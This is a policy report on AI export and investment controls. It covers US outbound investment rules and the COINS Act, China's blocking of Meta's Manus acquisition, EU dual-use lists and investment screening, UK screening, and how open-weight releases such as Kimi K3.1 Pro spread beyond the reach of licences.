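Suppose a US venture fund wants to pay $40 million for a tenth of a private AI company in Hangzhou. The company trained its best model with 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly the training compute of DeepSeek's V3. The figure falls between the two general thresholds:

10^23 < 3 × 10^24 < 10^25.

The model used 30 times the compute that triggers the notice requirement, but only 30 percent of the compute that triggers the ban. The fund may therefore buy the shares without permission, but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing. The Treasury may send only an acknowledgement in response.

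Many developers do not publish their training compute, so the fund's harder task is to establish the figure before it invests. It can ask the company or estimate the figure from the model's active parameters and training tokens. Under the rule, an evasive answer is a warning sign, and a fund that invests without a proper inquiry may be treated as having had reason to know the true figure. If that figure was 1.2 × 10^25, the Treasury could force the fund to sell and impose a civil penalty of up to $80 million, twice the value of the deal. Deliberate violations can also lead to prison.

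Small changes in the facts would lead to a different result:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The company trained the model mainly on protein sequences | Ban |
| The company is on the Entity List | Ban |
| The company intends the model for the Chinese military | Ban |
| The fund buys ordinary shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange | No duty |
| The company's only model is an office assistant trained with 5 × 10^22 operations | No duty |

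If the company later trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the fund could keep its shares but could not buy more in the next funding round.

### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

The program first rested on an executive order, which any president could have withdrawn. On 18 December 2025 Congress wrote it into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the program, lets the Treasury add other technologies and is to stay in effect for seven years.

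The Act also extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (only while it remained under Nicolás Maduro's government), according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that investors will be able to ask the Treasury confidentially whether a planned deal is legal. Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years, more than three times what CFIUS had in 2025 for screening foreign investment in the United States (Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025)).

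The Treasury proposed rules to implement the Act on 22 October 2026. For AI, the proposal would replace the thresholds with a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The fund in the example could no longer buy its stake. The proposal would also add biotechnology, including work on many medicines. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in the Associated Press article *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that only investments above $50,000 would count and that stock purchases would remain exempt.

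The research firm Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the flat ban to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single measure. A ban would also spare investors the work of estimating training compute. But the proposed definition of an AI system includes industrial robots, vehicles and drones that run on a model, so an American could not invest in a Chinese maker of AI-guided farm drones, however simple the software. A week earlier, China had taken the opposite approach by setting numerical thresholds for models and agents in its draft catalogue.

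The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December 2026, and the Act requires final rules by 13 March 2027. Until those rules take effect, the 2025 rule and its compute thresholds still apply, and the new rules would not be retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up founded in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, and that spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore, which allowed it to avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China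 Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

Meta acquired Manus on 29 December 2025. Most reports put the price at $2 billion or slightly more, although Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* gives $2.5 billion. Meta started to build Manus's technology into its chatbots, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

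On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, announced an assessment of whether the deal broke rules on foreign investment, technology transfer or export controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). In March the authorities called two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Meta said that the deal was legal and that it expected a good outcome.

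The decision came on 27 April from a different agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner. Its office for the security review of foreign investment issued a one-sentence statement prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and telling the parties to withdraw. The statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), an Associated Press story.

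**The legal grounds.** The NDRC cited Chinese laws and regulations only in general terms and gave no reasons for its decision. Based on which office issued the decision, the law firm O'Melveny infers that the NDRC relied on China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) thinks this is probably the first publicly reported case in which China has used the Measures to stop a foreign takeover of an AI company.

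TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) offers another explanation, that the parties reportedly failed to follow the procedures for exporting technology and data. This may be true, but it was not the order's stated basis. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that the NDRC could have used export controls but did not, possibly because the export catalogue had no specific entry for advanced agents. The ministries did not propose one until October, when they also began to require companies to register changes of control.

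Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus took months. By 11 June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced its return to independence. It gave some users until 23 August to save their work before it deleted data they had created since the day of the acquisition, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

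China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the founders were running Manus independently again by September, but that its ownership was still unsettled, with talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

### Why the move to Singapore did not help

Meta bought a Singaporean company that still had two active affiliates in Beijing. TechNode reports that the company had not legally separated its Chinese entities and the origins of its technology from the rest of the business. If the Singapore parent controlled those affiliates, Meta gained control of them too, making the purchase partly a foreign investment in China. The NDRC may also have taken a broader view. O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, and concludes that moving abroad does not protect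 a company whose founders, core technology or research still have links to mainland China.

China's power over the founders probably mattered as much as the legal theory. An order from Beijing has no automatic force in Singapore or California, but the authorities could keep Xiao and Ji in China wherever the company was registered. Other founders with family, staff or property in China would be in a similar position. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders. Those who want to sell to a foreign company now have a reason to start abroad, before they have a Chinese business for the government to protect.

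The move to Singapore helped Manus more under American law, but it didn't fully solve the problem there either. The Treasury looked into Benchmark's investment in 2025 but, according to Rhodium Group, struggled to justify the review after Manus moved. Under the current rule, a Singaporean company run from Singapore still counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens own at least half of it, even if they live abroad. If new investors reduce that share below half, the company may fall outside the rule.

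The October proposal would narrow this route by covering companies that a Chinese person can direct by contract or other means, and by considering where a company does most of its business as well as where its managers run it from. Rhodium thinks the Treasury wants to prevent a "Manus 2.0".

The American rule treats a takeover more leniently than a minority stake. A US buyer may acquire a Chinese AI company if the buyer buys out all the Chinese owners and the company then no longer counts as Chinese. Such a purchase brings the technology under American control, which China's review is meant to stop. US rules can therefore discourage American investors from funding the growth of a start-up like Manus, while China forbids an American company to buy it.

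### CFIUS and foreign buyers

The US equivalent of China's review is CFIUS, a committee of government departments, led by the Treasury, that screens foreign investment in the United States. It examines mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business, and can require changes to a deal. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some smaller investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. If the committee cannot resolve a security risk, the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell.

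On 2 January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to sell the chip business it had bought for about $3 million from the American company Emcore in 2024. The business makes optical chips, which can carry data between servers in AI data centres. The link to AI is indirect, but the Treasury's October proposal would also ban American investment in Chinese makers of optical components for AI data centres.

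CFIUS judges each deal on its facts, whereas the outbound program sets general rules and leaves investors to apply them. Case-by-case review is more precise but slower. In February 2026 the U.S. Treasury asked for comments on a faster process for investors it already knows (*Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026).

### Know-how or only money

Supporters of outbound screening argue that investment can strengthen a rival. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up "military-relevant capabilities" just as a transfer of technology can. The argument is strongest for early venture investment, because an experienced investor may teach a young company how to hire, sell and expand. The exemption for listed shares fits this reasoning, since someone who buys a few Alibaba shares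 gives the company no advice.

Critics reply that a good Chinese company will find another investor. According to the Congressional Research Service, some American business groups support the 2025 rule's targeted approach but worry that foreign firms will replace American ones in China. European investors, whose governments mainly screen incoming deals, could buy the stakes that Americans must refuse. Congress has therefore told officials to encourage other countries to adopt similar rules. Even if they all did, Chinese investors could still provide the money, though not necessarily the same contacts and experience abroad.

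The Manus case provides some evidence for both sides. Reversing the sale kept Meta from acquiring the founders and future versions of the product, so the review did more than change the source of funds. But the NDRC acted four months after the deal closed, when Meta had already begun to use the technology. Deleting customers' data does not remove what Meta's engineers learned in that time. To stop the transfer of know-how, a government has to review a deal before the companies start working together.

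The American rule has a related weakness, because investors can file a notice up to 30 days after they pay. Notices are therefore more useful for tracking investment than for stopping it. The U.S. Treasury received about 100 notices for chips and AI together in the program's first 21 months. That count leaves out deals that investors abandoned because of the rule and companies that raised the same money elsewhere, so it is not enough to judge the rule's effect. The COINS Act requires an annual report to Congress on enforcement, with the first due by June 2027.

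## The European Union: AI on the critical technology lists

The United States and China designed their controls around models that their own companies make, but the European Union has few frontier developers, the best known being Mistral in Paris. EU trade rules mostly concern chips, the machines that make them and the ownership of AI companies, and the EU's dual-use list has no entry for model weights. The AI Act, which is not an export control, regulates models offered in the EU wherever their developers are based.

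In October 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked member states to assess the risks in ten technology areas that it considered critical to economic security. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Signals Increased Scrutiny in Semiconductors, AI, Quantum Technologies, and Biotechnologies*, the Commission judged four of these areas highly likely to present the most sensitive and immediate risks: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. The main concern was "technology leakage", the loss of know-how to countries that might use it against European interests. The recommendation did not restrict trade, but it set priorities for later measures, beginning with investment.

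### Investment out of and into Europe

On 15 January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies. Unlike the US outbound rules, the recommendation has no target countries, though the Commission encouraged governments to focus on higher-risk ones, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* (2025). Mondaq's *European Commission calls on Member States to review outbound investments* adds that the review covers deals completed since 1 January 2021 in any country outside the EU. It therefore includes investments in American as well as Chinese AI companies.

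The recommendation is not binding and does not require investors to get permission. The Commission asked governments for a first report by 15 July 2025 and a fuller one by 30 June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Commission issues Recommendation (EU) 2025/63*. It planned to use the findings to decide whether Europe needed further rules. This approach is slower than the American one of restricting deals first, but it could show how much European money and expertise goes into sensitive companies abroad.

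The EU has gone further on foreign purchases of European companies. Its 2019 regulation on foreign investment let each government decide whether to screen at all. The revised regulation, which the Council of member governments adopted on 8 June 2026, requires every member state to screen investment in a common set of sectors that includes AI, semiconductors and dual-use items. Governments may screen more than this minimum. According to Paul Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*, the revised rules take full effect on 17 January 2028.

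The new regulation also covers foreign investors that buy through a subsidiary inside the EU. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for blocking such a purchase, in which a Hungarian company with an ultimate parent in Bermuda wanted to buy a gravel producer. From 2028, if a Chinese group uses its Luxembourg subsidiary to buy a Lisbon developer whose work falls within the regulation's AI category, Portugal will need a procedure for reviewing the deal. It must also notify the Commission and other member states if the case meets the criteria for high risk. But Portugal will still make the decision, because national governments keep sole responsibility for screening decisions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026).

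### Chips and quantum computers on the dual-use list

The EU's main export control law is the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. Its Annex I lists the items that need a licence to leave the EU. The list is the same in all member states, but national authorities issue the licences. The Commission updates the list about once a year, and the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object. The latest version took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software maker AEB.

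AI chips joined the list a year earlier, through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). That version covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000, and any computer that contains one. It uses the same formula as the United States but a higher threshold than the American 4,800. Nvidia's H100, at about 15,800, is far above both. The older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives:

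312 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100 is in the top tier of US controls but below the EU threshold. The EU entry also has no test for performance density, so it does not cover small, dense chips that the United States controls.

A technical note in the 2025 text appears to repeat a mistake from the American rule. Its example of a chip that reaches the threshold of 6,000 is one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. But 300 × 16 is 4,800, the US threshold, and the correct number would be 375. An exporter who relied on the example would think the A100 was on the list, although the formula excludes it. The November 2026 update added more advanced computing chips and assemblies, so exporters of chips below the 2025 threshold have to check again.

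For quantum computers, the 2025 list combines the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with the error rate of operations on pairs of qubits. Small machines are on the list only if they are very accurate:

| Working qubits | On the list if the error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
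| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A quantum computer with 150 qubits needs a licence if its error rate is 0.05 percent but not if it is 0.5 percent. The list excludes quantum annealers, which are more specialised machines, but includes some of the refrigerators, amplifiers and test equipment that engineers need to build a quantum computer.

### Model weights and AI services

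The computer category of the 2025 list has no entry for model weights or AI services, and AEB's summary of the 2026 additions does not mention any. Weights do not fit easily under the existing entries either. The software entry for AI computers covers programs specially designed to develop or produce those computers, not the programs that run on them. The technology entry covers know-how needed to develop, produce or use the equipment, and operating a server does not require a language model's weights.

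SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a model's weights as essentially its "knowledge". It notes that control lists apply to items that meet specific technical specifications. Training compute could be such a specification, as it was in the US entry for weights, but the EU has not adopted one for exports.

An older entry on the list could apply to some AI systems. It covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. An agent built to write and deliver intrusion software could qualify. A general-purpose model with the same ability probably would not, because its developer did not design it specially for that purpose. China's draft ban on exporting AI for malicious code leaves this distinction less clear. The EU also exempts the sharing of know-how for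 reporting software flaws or responding to cyberattacks, which protects much ordinary security research.

Even if the EU listed weights, its general exclusion for software "in the public domain" would exempt most open-weight models. It is less clear whether API access would count as an export. The Dual-Use Regulation defines an export to include making software available in electronic form to people outside the EU. A customer in Nairobi who downloads a model's weights clearly receives the software, but one who only sends questions to a server in Paris arguably does not.

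### When an unlisted AI system needs a licence

The EU can still control an AI system that is not on the list. Article 4 of the regulation lets national authorities require an authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item that is or may be intended for:

- weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them,
- certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or
- use in military goods that someone exported without permission.

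The requirement applies once a national authority has told the exporter about such a use, as with an American is-informed letter. An exporter who already knows of the use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. For example, a Berlin company planning to license an image-recognition model to a drone maker in Belarus would have to notify the German authority if it knew the buyer would build the model into military drones.

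The clause on military use does not seem to apply to China. The regulation recognises embargoes based on a formal decision of the Council, the United Nations Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, but the EU's embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989.

Member states can also require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) includes such rules for the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia. The same model could therefore need a licence when exported from Antwerp but not when exported from a country without such a rule, even if both exporters had the same doubts about the buyer.

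**Cyber-surveillance.** Article 5 covers unlisted items specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. An authority can require a licence if such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. As under Article 4, an exporter who learns of such a use, here through its own checks, must tell the authority and await its decision. The National Law Review gives facial recognition software as an example of the technology that prompted these rules.

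Article 5 would probably cover an AI system designed to search intercepted phone calls for political opponents. It would not cover an ordinary chatbot, even though a police force could use one to summarise the same calls. As general-purpose models improve, governments have less need for products specially designed for surveillance, so Article 5 may leave out more of the systems that could do this harm.

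### Controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that agrees on common lists of weapons and dual-use items. Members decide by consensus and then put the lists into their own laws. Russia belongs to the group, but China does not. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has repeatedly vetoed new entries. France, the Netherlands, Spain and several other EU members responded with national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. As a result, a quantum computer might need a licence in one EU country but not in its neighbour.

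The Commission could not add the missing items at will. Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets it change the list to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international groups. In a January 2024 policy paper, the Commission asked for a way to include items that most Wassenaar members supported but a few had blocked. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* says the paper already suggested using Article 17 for this.

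On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed to control the items concerned, but its EU members had, and the Commission treated that as sufficient. It gave the items numbers in the 500s, such as 3A501 for chips and 4A506 for quantum computers. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, which cites the Financial Times, this was the first time since Russia's invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

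Some governments had long resisted controls of this kind. When the EU was rewriting its regulation, several preferred to use national measures or press for changes at Wassenaar, according to Akin Gump's *The Recast Dual Use Regulation*. Russia's vetoes made pressing for changes at Wassenaar useless for many new technologies, and the spread of national lists weakened the case for national measures.

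The new method makes the rules more uniform within the EU and stops Russia from deciding what Europe can control, but other Wassenaar members, such as India and Turkey, have not promised to control the same items. Governments that cooperate informally can copy one another's definitions, as the EU did with the American TPP formula, but small differences remain, like the one that affects the A100. Wassenaar still matters for less disputed items. Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, notes that the latest update to the EU list includes Wassenaar decisions from 2025 as well as the EU's own additions.

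### The United Kingdom's investment law

Outside the EU, the United Kingdom put AI on a list of sensitive sectors in its National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022. The list originally had 17 sectors, including quantum technologies, computing hardware and synthetic biology. Buyers of more than 25 percent of a company in one of these sectors must get approval first, and a deal completed without it is void.

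The 2021 regulations limit the AI category to companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cybersecurity. A company that makes only a writing assistant might not have to notify, but ministers can call in deals outside the list if they suspect a security risk.

The first deal that ministers blocked, in July 2022, was a licence for Beijing Infinite Vision Technology to use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology. The technology puts a camera sensor and the processors that analyse its images on the same chip, which is useful for robots and weapons. The EU's investment regulation would not cover a licence like this because the Chinese company was not buying a stake in a business. An EU government would have to use export controls instead, which would apply only if the technology was listed or came under a catch-all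 clause.

Such interventions are rare. In the year to March 2025, the British government received 1,143 notifications and issued 17 final orders, which impose conditions or stop a deal. That is about 1.5 percent of the number of notifications, though the figure does not include buyers who gave up before notifying.

### Chipmaking machines and European leverage

Other countries' controls often affect Europe. The AI Diffusion Rule left 17 EU members off its partner list, and the June 2026 order cut off European users of Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, China also barred exports of dual-use items to 14 EU organisations in retaliation for EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) names the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall and III-V Lab, a French semiconductor laboratory, among the EU organisations.

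The EU is also home to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Every leading chipmaker needs these machines to print the smallest patterns on advanced chips. They were already on the Wassenaar list, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

The 2025 update extended the EU list to many of ASML's older immersion machines, which print through a layer of water. The list estimates the smallest feature that a machine can print as:

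smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens gathers, and K is a number fixed by the regulation. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. The older entry sets K at 0.35, which gives about 50 nanometres, above the limit of 45. The new entry sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres and meets the limit. To be covered, a machine must also align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres, so some less precise models remain outside the entry. The Netherlands has controlled the better immersion machines since 2023, and the same rule now applies across the EU.

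The November 2026 update added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, cleaning wafers one at a time and inspecting EUV masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. A Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy these tools must use older ones or wait for domestic suppliers. This gives Europe more influence over China's future supply of AI chips than over the models themselves.

That influence is limited. The Dutch government, not the Commission, licenses ASML's exports, and it tightened them under strong American pressure. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they go. China provided more than a third of the company's sales in 2024, so each new restriction is expensive.

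Europe would find it hardest to use ASML's machines as leverage against the United States, because the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips use them. If the Netherlands withheld machines or repairs because Washington had cut off access to a model, it would also reduce the supply of chips for Europe's own data centres. In practice, Europe can use its strongest export control mainly when it agrees with the United States.

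China also has leverage. In September 2025 the Dutch government took special powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the company's technology would leave Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned they would run out of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so the dispute shows that a country can put pressure on another without the most advanced technology.

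### Changes after 2026

The European Commission is evaluating the whole Dual-Use Regulation, including Article 5 on cyber-surveillance, which may take until September 2028. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* announced a public consultation that ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* reports that the Commission has also proposed an EU-level review of some large foreign investments, alongside the national reviews.

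A member state can already control model weights on its own under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows national controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Other members can then require licences for the same item on the basis of that national list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. If all 27 members agreed, they could also make a joint commitment like the one of May 2025, and the Commission could add model weights to the common list in its next annual update.

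## Published weights and distillation: spread without a licensed export

A government that controls exports of model weights must also decide how to treat weights that a developer publishes. The United States exempted published weights from its 2025 control, and China has promised automatic licences for publishing them. A company can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. If the company then publishes its model, anyone with enough chips can use those abilities without anyone having applied for an export licence.

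### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing AI company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, a week after China's draft export controls appeared. It put the weights on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, on 4 November (5 November in China), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a version of Kimi K3, released in July, with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports that it ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' tasks. It would therefore meet the size test in China's draft, but its Agent Arena rank would not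 meet the top-ten test.

During training, Moonshot noticed that its model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

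It then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results for two other models as well:

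| Model | Weights public? | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | No | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Yes | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By this test it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model and the unfiltered version would have scored above it. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

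It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered the release with MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they license a technology on the draft list for use abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the social media post that announced the first two registrations, which names only those two companies. 凤凰网's report of the Moonshot release mentions neither a registration nor a licence. Moonshot did not need a licence under the draft catalogue, because the ministries had not adopted it. The K3.1 Pro weights were not public until November, though Moonshot might argue that the model is only an improved version of K3, whose weights were already public.

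### Why publication defeats a licence

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to most "published" software and technology. Under section 734.7(a), material is published if the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting a file on an open website is enough. A model that meets this definition is outside the EAR, so the regulations do not restrict who downloads it or in which country.

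Some open-weight models have licence conditions that make it less certain whether they count as published. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that a model's status depends on its licence terms. Microsoft told the government in 2024 that a published model must be available "without limitation on distribution", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026). That clause restricts commercial use more than it restricts passing on copies, so K3 probably still counts as published. The question matters less now that the US control list has no entry for weights.

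The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the exclusion for published material by regulation and can narrow it the same way. It did so in 2020 for certain computer files used to make gun parts, so those files remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Some encryption software also remains controlled after publication. BIS could make a similar exception for model weights, though it would face the free-speech objections that arose over encryption.

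China's draft leads to a similar result in two steps. The developer gets an automatic licence to publish a model. Every later copy then counts as public technology, which MOFCOM told the press in October stays outside the catalogue. MOFCOM gives the growth of an open-source "ecosystem" as its reason. In August, before the draft appeared, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out that President Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. Automatic licences favour openness for now, but they also give officials a procedure they could tighten.

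Neither government can undo a release. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous ability in K3.1 Pro, it could change its own service, and both Moonshot and Hugging Face could take down the files. This would not affect a copy already downloaded to a machine in São Paulo, whether or not the machine was online. Anthropic, by contrast, could turn off Claude Fable 5 for all its users on the day it received the US order.

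### Control before release

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The three obvious candidates are the developer before publication, the chips that run the model, and the companies that host it for others.

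Of these, only a licence requirement before publication could keep the weights from spreading at all. Moonshot released the weights 12 days after its announcement, and officials could have used such an interval for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the earlier Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, they found that it was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with such tasks. A regulator with the power to delay publication could have asked Moonshot to fix the safeguards first.

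For a Chinese developer, however, that regulator would have to be in Beijing. A US requirement would bind mainly American developers, and foreign ones could supply the market instead. According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and promoted it as a model that any company could run regardless of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model long before the order, but the order gave foreign customers a reason to try it.

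An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would cost the United States influence. It suggests judging each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants mandatory safety testing for all models, wherever they come from. Testing addresses what a model can do, which a rule based on the developer's nationality does not. But a government can impose a test on a foreign developer only by limiting its access to something, such as domestic customers. A developer that gives its model away may not need income from those customers.

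### Chips that run the model

A file of weights is useless without the hardware to run it, and K3.1 Pro needs far more than a home computer. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the size of the weights at 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so even the 4-bit version needs at least ten of them, or in practice two standard servers with eight chips each.

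A single H200 is powerful enough to need a US licence for export to China, but running one copy of the model takes far less computing power than the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Sixteen H200s have a TPP of:

16 × 15,800 = 252,800.

The rule applies above 12 million TPP. A Chinese company could run 47 copies of the model at once on chips rented abroad without exceeding that limit. A criminal group would need only one copy, and renting the hardware for it would cost $48 an hour, assuming $3 an hour per chip. Chip controls can limit how many copies someone runs, but they are poorly suited to preventing someone from running one.

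Export controls have little effect on where a published model is popular. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that a company can spread its influence by publishing weights even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. Many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. Publication is therefore a partial way around the chip controls, because Moonshot's customers can run its models through suppliers that are able to buy Nvidia's newest chips, which Moonshot cannot easily buy itself.

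Chip controls have more effect earlier, when a developer trains the next model. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on research and efficiency instead. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing competitive models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek. According to an article in Just Security, controls may buy time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI once developers worldwide are adapting open models.

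### Hosting services

Most people who use a very large open model do so through a company that runs it for them. After K3's weights came out in July, seven providers soon offered it through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, most at Moonshot's price. These providers are identifiable businesses that can check customers, block harmful requests and cut off a model, much as Anthropic can with its own. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that the companies providing access are often in the best position to act.

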